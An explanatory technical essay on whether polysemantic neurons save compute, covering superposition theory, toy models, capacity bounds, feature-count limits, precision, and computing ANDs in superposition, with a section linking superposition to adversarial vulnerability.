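# Does it save compute for neurons to represent several concepts at once?

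## What does it mean to say that polysemantic neurons save compute?

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a well-known example, neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The neuron responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. To check whether it was detecting some subtle visual trait that cats and cars share, the researchers looked at artificial images optimised to activate it strongly. The images showed feline eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no common trait. Language models have such neurons too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that one neuron in a small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers)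 and Korean text.

These neurons hinder interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Olah and colleagues point out that if one neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations. A common explanation of why such neurons exist is that sharing neurons lets a network handle more concepts than it has neurons, and so perform better on a given budget. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, write that polysemanticity may let models represent more concepts with limited compute, which reduces the compute needed for training. They add that networks with one concept per neuron may be impractical until orders of magnitude more compute is available. Whether they are right depends on what a shared neuron saves.

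### Neurons, features and training

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function to produce its activation. The simplest common activation function is the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A layer is a set of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel, and its width, *m*, is the number of neurons in it. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts.

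Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, most of what researchers call neurons sit in feed-forward blocks. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) gives the formula for such a block:

$$h = \mathrm{act}(\tilde{h} W_1)\, W_2$$

Here $\tilde{h}$ is the list of numbers that describes the current token, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, and the neurons are the entries after the activation function and before $W_2$. A neuron fires when its value is positive.

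Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

A feature, or concept in everyday language, is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French". A monosemantic, or dedicated, neuron responds to only one feature. The term "feature" is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and lean towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular. It is also awkward for judging efficiency because, unlike the looser definition above, it assumes that networks would use dedicated neurons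 if they were large enough.

### Sharing without saving

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, "there is a dog" and "there is a car". In a simple arrangement, the dog feature changes only neuron 1's activation and the car feature changes only neuron 2's. If we plot the two activations as a point on a plane, each feature is a direction along one axis.

If we now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, a dog gives the activations (0.71, 0.71) and a car gives (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, so each is polysemantic. But the two directions are still perpendicular, so we can read the dog feature by multiplying each activation by 0.71 and adding the results. This gives 1 for a dog alone, 0 for a car alone, and 1 for a dog with a car. The two neurons still represent only two features, so the rotation saves no compute.

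Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this rotation to separate polysemanticity, which concerns how neurons respond, from superposition, which concerns the feature directions themselves. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point with three concepts, which a change of coordinates can spread across the neurons without altering the network's visible behaviour.

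In a real layer, the rotation would affect the result, because a ReLU would set the −0.71 to zero. Elhage and colleagues argue that activation functions therefore make features somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons, though this isn't guaranteed.

Superposition means representing more features than a layer has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. If the same two-neuron layer represents five features, their directions can no longer all be perpendicular. If they are spread evenly, like the spokes of a wheel, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and a reading of one feature picks up about 31% of the value of an active neighbour. This error, called interference, is the tradeoff for representing five features with two neurons.

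So superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but a neuron can also look mixed because of a rotation or some accident of training. The efficiency argument applies only when superposition is the cause. Recent surveys often don't clearly separate polysemanticity from superposition, its proposed explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for instance, attributes neurons with several meanings to representational constraints and superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

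### The argument in steps

InceptionV1 also contains the example that first made the economic explanation attractive. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in one of its middle layers that detects only cars, with wheels at the bottom of the part of the image it covers and car windows at the top. The next layer has no neuron dedicated to cars and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network mixed the features after it had already formed a clean car detector, which suggests that the mixing has some use. The researchers proposed that it frees neurons for more important tasks, and that it works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

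Generalised from cars and dogs to whole networks, the argument has five premises:

1. There are more useful features than a network has neurons.
2. Each feature is active on only a small share of inputs.
3. Because active features seldom collide, they can share neurons at the price of a small error.
4. A network with dedicated neurons would have to be much larger to perform as well.
5. A larger network costs more to train.

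If all five hold, sharing neurons makes a given level of performance cheaper to train.

Language plausibly has many features, most of them rare. Elhage and colleagues point out, for example, that most tokens have nothing to do with Martin Luther King. They also note that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the researchers themselves, who presumably come up in far fewer than one token in a million. A model that covers such people must have an enormous number of features. This is an inference from examples, though, because nobody has a full list of the features in a language model. The experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition* can't settle whether features in real text are plentiful and rare, because the researchers built both properties into their synthetic data and tested only what follows from them.

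Whether sharing neurons causes only a small error depends on how many features the layer has to fit and what the network does with them. Passing a value to a later layer is less demanding than combining several values into a new one.

Elhage and colleagues judge that a network with *n* neurons in superposition likely performs like a monosemantic one with *kn* neurons. They say *k* may be large but don't give a value for it. They also dispute the last premise, writing that the fundamental constraint is arithmetic rather than neurons. In the most common designs, the amount of arithmetic rises with the number of neurons, but a designer can change one without changing the other.

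### A small network that imitates a larger one

The comparison with a bigger, monosemantic network comes from Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that the trained networks people observe are in some sense "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks".

Imagine a large network with one neuron for each of *d* features, where each neuron connects to only a few others and nearly all are silent on any given input. A layer of this network can be compressed into *m* neurons, with *m* much smaller than *d*, by giving each original neuron a direction in the small layer that is nearly perpendicular to the others. When a few of the original neurons would be active, the small layer holds the sum of their directions. The next layer can then read along any one direction and recover roughly what the corresponding neuron would have put out. The error in this recovery is called interference, and it arises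 because the directions are not exactly perpendicular. On this picture, a polysemantic neuron is one that contributes to the directions of many imagined neurons.

The large network in this picture is hypothetical. The evidence for the picture comes from very small networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. The picture is still useful because it exposes a gap in the argument that polysemantic neurons save compute. The imagined network is huge, but most of its neurons are idle at any moment and most of its possible connections are missing. Running it takes a lot of compute only if idle neurons and connections of weight zero have to be computed too. An ordinary dense network, in which nearly all weights are nonzero and all of them are used on every input, spends compute on both.

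### Four things a shared neuron might save

Versions of the efficiency argument differ on what is saved when concepts share neurons. Olah and colleagues said it was neurons. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* calls superposition an efficient use of limited parameters. Bereska and Gavves refer to compute and cheaper training. These are separate quantities, and the amount of arithmetic per token is a fourth.

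In a dense network, the number of weights determines the compute per token and, together with the number of tokens, the training compute. For example, a feed-forward block that receives 1,000 numbers, has 4,000 neurons and outputs 1,000 numbers has 1,000 × 4,000 weights on the way in and as many on the way out, 8 million in all. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes about 16 million operations. Training also requires working backwards through the block to calculate how to adjust the weights, which by the usual rule of thumb triples the total to about 48 million operations per token. Multiplying that figure by the number of training tokens gives the block's training compute.

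If the block gets ten times as many neurons and nothing else changes, every quantity grows tenfold. If the lists of numbers that pass between blocks also become ten times longer, the weights grow a hundredfold, so the compute needed for a "ten times wider" network depends on which kind of widening is meant.

In a mixture of experts, the number of neurons doesn't by itself determine the amount of arithmetic per token. The model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks on each token, so neurons that matter only for German text need not run on French text. The table compares a tenfold increase in neurons under the two designs for the same number of training tokens, excluding the small amount of compute used to choose which blocks to run.

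| Resource | What it counts | Dense block, 10× the neurons | 10× the neurons, a tenth of them run per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Units in the block | 10× | 10× |
| Stored parameters | Weights held in memory | 10× | 10× |
| Arithmetic per token | Operations to process one token | 10× | about 1× |
| Training compute | Operations over the whole training run | 10× | about 1× |

In the dense block, using fewer neurons saves both memory and arithmetic. In the mixture of experts, it would save memory but might save hardly any arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues imagine the extreme case, a machine that spends arithmetic only on the neurons that fire. On such a machine, one could split each polysemantic neuron into dedicated ones without adding arithmetic, so saving compute would no longer be a reason for concepts to share neurons.

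Using fewer neurons may not save parameters. Shi and colleagues note that a single linear map that reads *d* features out of *m* neurons needs *m* × *d* weights. Reading 100,000 features out of a layer of only 1,000 neurons would therefore take 100 million weights.

Training compute also depends on how many tokens a network needs to reach a given loss, and superposition might affect that number separately. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2026), who trained a small "student" network to imitate a "teacher". When the student had to squeeze its features through a narrow layer, its loss fell much more steeply, with a fitted exponent up to ten times as large. No one has established a comparable speed-up in language models. In the literature they surveyed, Shi and colleagues found no general result that superposition makes networks more efficient in parameters or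 in the arithmetic needed to run them.

A fair comparison of designs holds performance fixed. The compute multiplier is the compute a design needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute an ordinary dense model needs to reach the same loss. If a dense model needs 10²¹ FLOP and a monosemantic design needs 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the multiplier is 3. A multiplier of 1 would mean that dedicated neurons need no extra compute. The "orders of magnitude" of Bereska and Gavves amount to a guess that the multiplier is a hundred or more. Comparing networks with equal numbers of neurons can't test that guess, because it measures how much worse the monosemantic network performs at that size, not how much compute would close the gap.

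### Three kinds of sparsity

The word "sparse" has so far described features, idle neurons and missing connections, and an argument that slides between them goes wrong quickly.

Feature sparsity means that each feature is active on a given input with only a small probability *p*. It depends on the data and on which properties of the data the network represents. Activation sparsity means that only a few neurons are active on a given input. Weight sparsity means that most of the network's weights are exactly zero, regardless of which neurons are active. Weight sparsity reduces the arithmetic only where the hardware can skip the zeros.

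A network's neurons can be in use on most tokens even when its features are sparse. Suppose a layer represents 100,000 features and each is active on one token in a thousand, so about 100 are active at a time. If each of those 100 has a direction that involves most of the layer's 1,000 neurons, then most neurons help represent some active feature on every token. Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as exploiting this difference between how rarely each feature is active and how often each neuron is used.

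Bricken and colleagues tested whether making neurons as sparse as the features would produce dedicated neurons. They trained models under pressure for sparse activations, up to the extreme in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Superposition disappeared, as expected, but the neurons stayed polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues use a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss is lower when the neuron has two meanings, even though this packs no extra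 features into the layer. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes alone would not yield fully monosemantic language models, because the standard training loss is lower when a model represents many features ambiguously than when it represents a few cleanly.

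## How can shared neurons store more concepts than dedicated ones?

The on-off neuron in Bricken and colleagues' example fires for both A and B, so later layers can't distinguish them. In superposition, by contrast, later layers must be able to recover each feature's value. The calculation that does this, called a readout, can be fairly accurate if it is nonlinear and the features are rare.

### Two features in one dimension

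Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case by hand. Two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are each independently on (1) with probability *p* and off (0) otherwise. The layer holds only one number, *h*.

A dedicated design stores the first feature, so $h = f_1$, and always reads the second as 0. It is wrong whenever the second feature is on. The error is the squared difference between a feature's true value and its reading, averaged over inputs and summed over both features. The dedicated design has an error of *p*.

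A shared design gives the two features opposite directions, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. It reads the first feature as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). There are only four possible inputs:

| $f_1$, $f_2$ | Probability | *h* | Readings | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − *p*)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | *p*(1 − *p*) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | *p*² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

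The shared design fails only when both features are on, because they then cancel, so its error is 2*p*². If each feature is on for 1% of inputs (*p* = 0.01), the error is 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for the dedicated design. Sharing has the lower error whenever *p* is below ½.

This comparison slightly favors shared neurons, because the dedicated design could read the missing feature as its average value, *p*, instead of 0. That would lower its error to *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.0099 when *p* is 0.01, and move the break-even point to ⅓. For rare features, this change makes almost no difference.

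The ReLU matters much more. Without it, the reading of the first feature is −1 whenever only the second is on. A linear readout can rescale *h* and add a constant, but it can explain at most half of the variance of the feature it reads, because half of the variance of *h* comes from the other feature. Making the features rarer doesn't raise this limit, because the errors and the feature become rarer together. The ReLU readout explains a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of the variance, which is about 99% when *p* is 0.01.

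### Three features in two dimensions

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The reading of each feature then includes −½ times the value of each of the others. When one feature is on alone, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU turns the negative ones into zeros, so the recovery is exact. When two features are on, each reads ½ instead of 1, and the third still reads 0. When all three are equally on, their directions cancel and the layer holds the same pair of zeros as when nothing is on, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

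In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use colours to illustrate the problem, with amounts of red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red, with one third of the maximum red and no green or blue, lands on the same point as a medium salmon, with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If no colour may contain more than two of the three components, each point represents only one colour, but this restriction excludes salmon and white.

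The layer needs one fewer dimension because it doesn't represent every combination of features. If three independent features are each on for 1% of inputs, all three are on together about once in a million inputs.

### What training finds

Elhage and colleagues tested whether ordinary training arrives at such arrangements. Their basic toy model squeezes a list of *d* feature values, *x*, into *m* numbers and then reconstructs the list:

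$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column *i* of the weight table *W*, written $W_i$, is the direction of feature *i*. The model uses the same directions to store features and to read them back. The biases, *b*, are adjustable constants. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with each feature's error multiplied by $I_i$, which represents how much the feature matters to the task.

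In one experiment, a model had to represent five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was off on 80% of inputs, the model stored the four most important ones as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was off on 90% of inputs, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Models without a ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

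The loss function explains the difference. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like this:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum shrinks as the model represents more features. The second measures interference, which in a linear model always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. With the ReLU, if a single feature is fully on, the interference term becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$, which is zero when the two features' directions point away from each other. A slightly negative bias also removes interference from small positive overlaps, but it lowers the model's outputs for features that are on.

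Elhage and colleagues then mapped when a feature gets its own dimension, shares one or isn't represented. They trained models with two features and one dimension, and varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. They also varied how often the features were active, from every input to one in a hundred. The transitions between the three outcomes were abrupt, because the best arrangement changes as soon as another has a lower loss.

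The on-off example shows the same pattern. If an error on the second feature counts *I* times as much as an error on the first, the weighted error is *Ip* for dropping the second, *p* for dropping the first, and (1 + *I*)*p*² for sharing. When *p* is 0.3, sharing gives the lowest error only if *I* is between about 0.43 and 2.3. When *p* is 0.01, it does so for any *I* between about 0.01 and 99. So common features share only when they are similar in importance, while rare features can share even when their importance differs greatly.

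Which features occur together also matters. The trained models used perpendicular directions for features that always occurred together, when there was room, and opposite directions for features that never did. This fits Olah and colleagues' guess that cars and dogs can share neurons because they rarely appear in the same place.

None of these experiments involves neurons in the strict sense, because rotating *h* and the weights together leaves the output unchanged. Elhage and colleagues so also trained models with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons. When features were active at least half the time, all five neurons were monosemantic. As features became rarer, the less important ones shared neurons while the most important still had dedicated neurons. When each feature was active on at most 4% of inputs, every feature was stored in a pair of neurons and every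 neuron was polysemantic.

These small models were hard to train, so the researchers trained 1,000 for each setting and kept the best. The task was artificial, since the hidden ReLU only restricted how the model could store its features. The researchers suspect that at least the neat geometric shapes are partly specific to the toy model. The more general finding, that features are more likely to share neurons when they are rare, also holds in a model that other researchers solved by hand.

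### Dividing up the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions of a layer as a budget. They define the capacity of feature *i* as the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including *i* itself. If no other direction overlaps with $W_i$, the capacity is 1. In the two-feature example, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = ½. In the three-feature example, it is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and in the pentagon it is ⅖. A feature that the model drops has a capacity of 0.

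The capacities of all features can add up to at most *m*, the number of dimensions. In each of these examples, they add up to exactly *m*. Two features with a capacity of ½ each fill one dimension, and three with ⅔ each or five with ⅖ each fill two.

If shifting a little capacity from feature B to feature A would lower the loss, the allocation isn't optimal. At the optimum, the marginal return on capacity (how much a little more of it would reduce the loss) is therefore equal for all features that share dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal return is still above that common level at a capacity of 1, and it gets nothing if its return is below that level even at a capacity of 0.

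Sharing is optimal only if returns also diminish, so that the first half of a dimension given to a feature is worth more than the second. If returns increase, giving one feature a whole dimension is always better than splitting it between two, so every feature gets either a full dimension or none.

Scherlis and colleagues work out when returns diminish for a model they can solve exactly. The correct output is a weighted sum of squared features, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature *i*. The model has fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features. If a neuron combines two features, squaring their sum also produces their product, which the correct output doesn't contain. That product is nonzero only when both features are on, so the error is less frequent when features are rarely on.

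The answer depends on kurtosis, which measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values. For a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of the fourth power, $\kappa = \mathrm{E}[x_i^4]$. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. At 3 or below, every feature gets a full dimension or none. Above 3, features share if their importance lies in the range

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\kappa-1} < v_i < \lambda$$

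where λ is the importance at which a feature earns a dimension of its own. Its value depends on the number of dimensions and on the competing features.

Suppose a feature is zero on most inputs and takes a positive or negative value of fixed size on a fraction *p* of them. Its kurtosis is 1/*p*, so sharing can help only if *p* is below ⅓. At *p* = 0.25, only features with an importance between 67% and 100% of λ share neurons. At *p* = 0.01, the range is 2% to 100%.

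These exact figures assume independent features and this particular task, though simulations by Scherlis and colleagues gave similar diagrams for several other activation functions. Capacity is also of little use for judging how well a nonlinear readout can recover a feature, because, as Scherlis and colleagues note, it equals the squared correlation between a feature and its linear reading. The ½ in the two-feature example is therefore the same ½ that limits a linear readout. The budget of *m* limits what linear readouts can recover from a layer, and any gain beyond it has to come from combining rare features with a nonlinear readout.

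### How many features fit

Spaces with many dimensions have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than two or three dimensions suggest. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the standard proof. If each direction is a random list of pluses and minuses, scaled to length 1, any two probably overlap very little. The number of directions that can coexist with all overlaps below a fixed limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For a limit of 0.1, which keeps every pair within six degrees of perpendicular, the paper's formula guarantees about 270,000 directions in 5,000 dimensions and about 72 billion in 10,000.

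This count compares directions two at a time, but interference accumulates when many features are active. If *k* features are active and each contributes an error of up to *μ*, the total error can reach *kμ*. To keep it below a tolerance *ε*, overlaps must stay below *ε*/*k*. The width this requires grows in proportion to $k^2 \log d / \varepsilon^2$, where *d* is the total number of features. Because the required width grows with the square of *k* but only with the logarithm of *d*, a layer can hold very many features as long as few are active at once.

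Garg and colleagues prove that no linear scheme does much better. For a single linear map to read every combination of *k* active features accurately, the width must grow at least as fast as $(k^2/\log k)\log(d/k)$. This holds even if the network reads features along different directions from the ones it stores them in. In a narrower layer, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interfere with each other. Counting those pairs shows that some feature has at least 2*k* others that interfere with its reading. At least *k* of these shift the reading in the same direction, so an input that activates *k* of those produces an error above the tolerance.

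They also show that adding a bias and an activation function doesn't significantly raise the number of features if every combination must be readable, including the worst. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU was decisive, because that example averages over all inputs and allows a complete failure on one in ten thousand.

A more powerful readout can handle every combination of active features with fewer neurons. Compressed sensing, a field of signal processing, uses a decoder that selects, from all lists of feature values that could have produced *h*, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With suitable directions, including random ones, this recovers any *k* active features exactly from a width of order *k* log(*d*/*k*). However, the decoder solves an optimisation problem for every input, while a network layer only takes weighted sums and applies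 an activation function. A network that ran this decoder would need extra arithmetic to make up for its narrow layer.

If occasional failures are acceptable, a readout that takes less compute is enough. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse when the readout from the toy models, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$, identifies exactly which on-off features are active. If features turn on at random and the directions are well spread, it succeeds with high probability for up to roughly *m*/log *d* active features. If it must succeed on every possible input, the guarantee drops to about √*m* active features.

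The table applies these results to the layer imagined in the previous section, with 100,000 features of which about 100 are active at a time. It leaves out constant factors and the error tolerance.

| Readout | Inputs it has to handle | Width, up to a constant | Width for *d* = 100,000 and *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dedicated neuron per feature | All | *d* | 100,000 |
| One linear map | Every combination of *k* features | *k*² log *d* is enough | No saving |
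| Weighted sums and a ReLU | Random combinations | *k* log *d* | About 1,200 |
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination of *k* features | *k* log(*d*/*k*) | About 700 |

Constant factors make the saving smaller than the table suggests. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03. With 100 features active and overlaps of random sign, the interference is typically about 0.3. If the network counts a feature as on when its reading exceeds 0.5, about 6% of the inactive features will exceed that by accident, producing more than 5,000 false alarms per input. With 10,000 dimensions, the interference falls to 0.1 and false alarms become rare. On this rough estimate, sharing reduces the width tenfold, whereas the table suggests a factor of nearly a hundred.

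Training may approach the better of these rates. In toy models, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that the width needed to represent all features grows with the average number active, and the estimated scaling matches *k* log(*d*/*k*). The loss continues to fall as the layer widens further. All of these figures are for storage, and computing new features from shared ones requires a wider layer.

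### Precision sets a limit that sharing can't raise

The counts so far treat activations as exact numbers. With unlimited precision, a single number could store any quantity of on-off features as its binary digits, although a single ReLU couldn't read them out. Real activations have limited precision. Shi and colleagues consider a layer whose *m* activations all lie between −*R* and *R*, with values distinguishable only if they are at least *δ* apart. Such a layer has at most

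$$\left(1+\frac{2R}{\delta}\right)^m$$

distinguishable states, and no choice of feature directions increases that number. The two-feature example, where *h* takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, shows the limit at work. There are four possible inputs and three values, so two inputs have to coincide.

This limit leaves room for superposition because rare features take few bits to represent. Specifying which 100 of 100,000 features are active takes about 1,140 bits, plus the bits for their strengths. A layer of 1,000 activations with 8 bits each has 8,000 bits. A layer of 100,000 dedicated on-off neurons has 100,000 bits, nearly all of which serve to distinguish combinations that never occur. Sharing neurons uses capacity that dedicated neurons leave idle, without increasing a layer's total capacity. A narrower layer therefore doesn't necessarily take less compute. If it relies on finer precision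 to keep features apart, the more precise arithmetic offsets some of the reduction in compute.

### The price of overlap

However one arranges *d* directions of length 1 in fewer than *d* dimensions, their overlaps satisfy

$$\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

Shi and colleagues derive this bound from the table of all overlaps, $W^{\top}W$. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to *d*. At most *m* of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least *d*²/*m*. That sum equals the sum of the squares of all entries, and subtracting the *d* contributed by the diagonal gives the bound. The opposite pair, the triangle and the pentagon meet it exactly. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average overlap must be at least about 0.03, so random directions are already close to the best possible.

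Language models can't avoid such overlap at their output. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, scores more than 128,000 possible next tokens from a list of only 4,096 numbers (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*).

On ordinary inputs, positive and negative overlaps largely cancel, but an attacker can look for inputs on which they don't. If all 100 active features in the 1,000-dimensional layer push a reading in the same direction, the interference rises from about 0.3 to about 3, enough to drown out a feature with a true value of 1. The training loss barely reflects this risk because it averages over ordinary inputs, so two networks with the same loss may differ in how easy they are to fool.

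Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy models by changing inputs by at most a tenth of the average input's size. As superposition formed, the models became more than three times as vulnerable, and vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Training the models on attacked inputs reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as large as the input. The researchers were reluctant to say how much of this applies to real networks, because adversarial examples have good explanations that don't involve superposition.

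Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to sort inputs into classes through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. From the resulting overlaps, they calculated which small change to an input should do the most damage. A standard attack, which searches for harmful changes without using that calculation, found nearly the same changes, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score 0.

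The same account explains why attacks often carry over from one model to another. Between 5% and 98% of attacks transferred, depending on how strongly correlations in the data forced separately trained models into the same arrangement. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The evidence is less direct in image classifiers, where successful attacks resembled the pattern of overlaps more closely as the researchers narrowed the layer before the output. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but networks can be vulnerable without it.

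Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and argue that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In their toy models, features per dimension and vulnerability have a correlation of about 0.99. For ResNet18, an image classifier, they could only measure superposition indirectly, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the classifier's activations as a few active units out of a very large set. It reconstructed the activations of more robust versions of ResNet18 more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Shi and colleagues caution that activations may be easier to reconstruct for other reasons, which Gorton and Lewis didn't rule out.

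Another measurement gives the opposite result in some cases. Bereska and colleagues (2025), whose results Shi and colleagues review, estimated the number of features from how evenly activity spreads over an autoencoder's units. When they trained networks to resist attacks, this number rose if the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, but fell if the task was complex or the network had little capacity. Neither measurement is a direct measure of how much feature directions overlap, so it remains unclear whether large networks become more robust by sharing less.

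## Does sharing save on computing with concepts, or only on storing them?

A layer can keep features for later use and also combine them into new ones. For example, it might combine "this text is French" and "this text is about law" into "this is a French legal text". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between these two tasks. Storage only requires the layer to keep features recoverable after an earlier part of the network has computed them, while computation requires its neurons to produce new features, possibly more of them than there are neurons.

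The simplest new feature is the AND of two on/off features, which is on only when both of them are on. No weighted sum can produce it. If the sum is $a x_1 + b x_2 + c$, its values for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to $a + b + 2c$, and so do its values for (1, 0) and (0, 1). For an AND, the first two values must add up to 1 and the other two to 0. An AND therefore needs a nonlinear step, which in a feed-forward block means a neuron. One neuron is enough:

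$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The sum inside the brackets is −1, 0 or 1, depending on how many of the two features are on, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0.

Even if every AND has its own neuron, sharing can still narrow the list of numbers that the neurons read. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide this list must be for neurons to read every pairwise AND from features stored along random directions. The width is of order *k* log *d*, as it is for storage. With 100,000 features and 100 active at a time, the paper's formulas give between about 19,000 and 26,000 dimensions, depending on how strictly errors are counted and whether the neurons' cutoff is tuned. The formulas are exact only in the limit of very large layers. The list would be four or five times narrower than if each feature had its own dimension, but each of the 5 billion pairs would still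 need a neuron unless several ANDs shared one.

### Computing ANDs with random connections

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how ANDs can share neurons. Their main task is to compute the ANDs of all pairs of *d* features, at most *k* of which are on. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so the obvious design has 499,500 neurons. The shared design works as follows:

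1. Each neuron reads a random selection of the features. It has a weight of 1 for any given feature with a small probability *q*, and a weight of 0 otherwise.
2. Each neuron has a bias of −1. Its output is therefore the number of its features that are on, minus one, or zero if none of them is on.
3. To read the AND of two features, one averages the outputs of all neurons that happen to read both.

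Suppose *q* is 5% and four features are on. If both features of a pair are on, every neuron in the average outputs at least 1. The two other active features each add 0.05 on average, so the reading is about 1.10. If only one feature of the pair is on, a neuron outputs something only if it also reads at least one of the three other active features, and the reading is about 0.15. If neither is on, a neuron outputs something only if it reads at least two of the four active features, and the reading is about 0.01. A cutoff of 0.5 separates the first case from the other two.

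The readings stay close to these averages only if each pair of features shares enough neurons. In a layer of 40,000 neurons, a pair shares about 100 (40,000 × 0.05²), and the reading of 0.15 typically varies by about 0.04. So on this rough estimate, 40,000 neurons can compute the ANDs that would take 499,500 neurons if each computed only one. Each of the 40,000 is polysemantic, since it reads about 50 features and contributes to the ANDs of 1,225 pairs.

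The saving disappears quickly when more features are active. With 20 features on instead of four, the reading for a pair with one active feature would rise from 0.15 to 0.95, well above the cutoff. A higher cutoff doesn't help if the number of active features varies, because the reading for a true AND is only 1 when only its two features are on. Lowering the 0.95 back to 0.15 requires a *q* of about 0.8%. For each pair to share 100 neurons at that *q*, the layer needs about 1.6 million neurons, three times as many as with one neuron per AND.

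### What the proofs guarantee

Hänni and colleagues want a guarantee that covers every pair at once, so they choose the connections more cautiously. They set *q* to log² *d*/√*m*, which gives each pair about log⁴ *d* shared neurons. For a fixed number of active features, the error is then of order log⁴ *d*/√*m*. To keep it below a tolerance *ε*, the layer needs a width of order

$$m \sim \frac{\log^8 d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

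The number of pairs grows with the square of *d*, while this width grows more slowly than any power of *d*, so the saving is very large when *d* is large enough.

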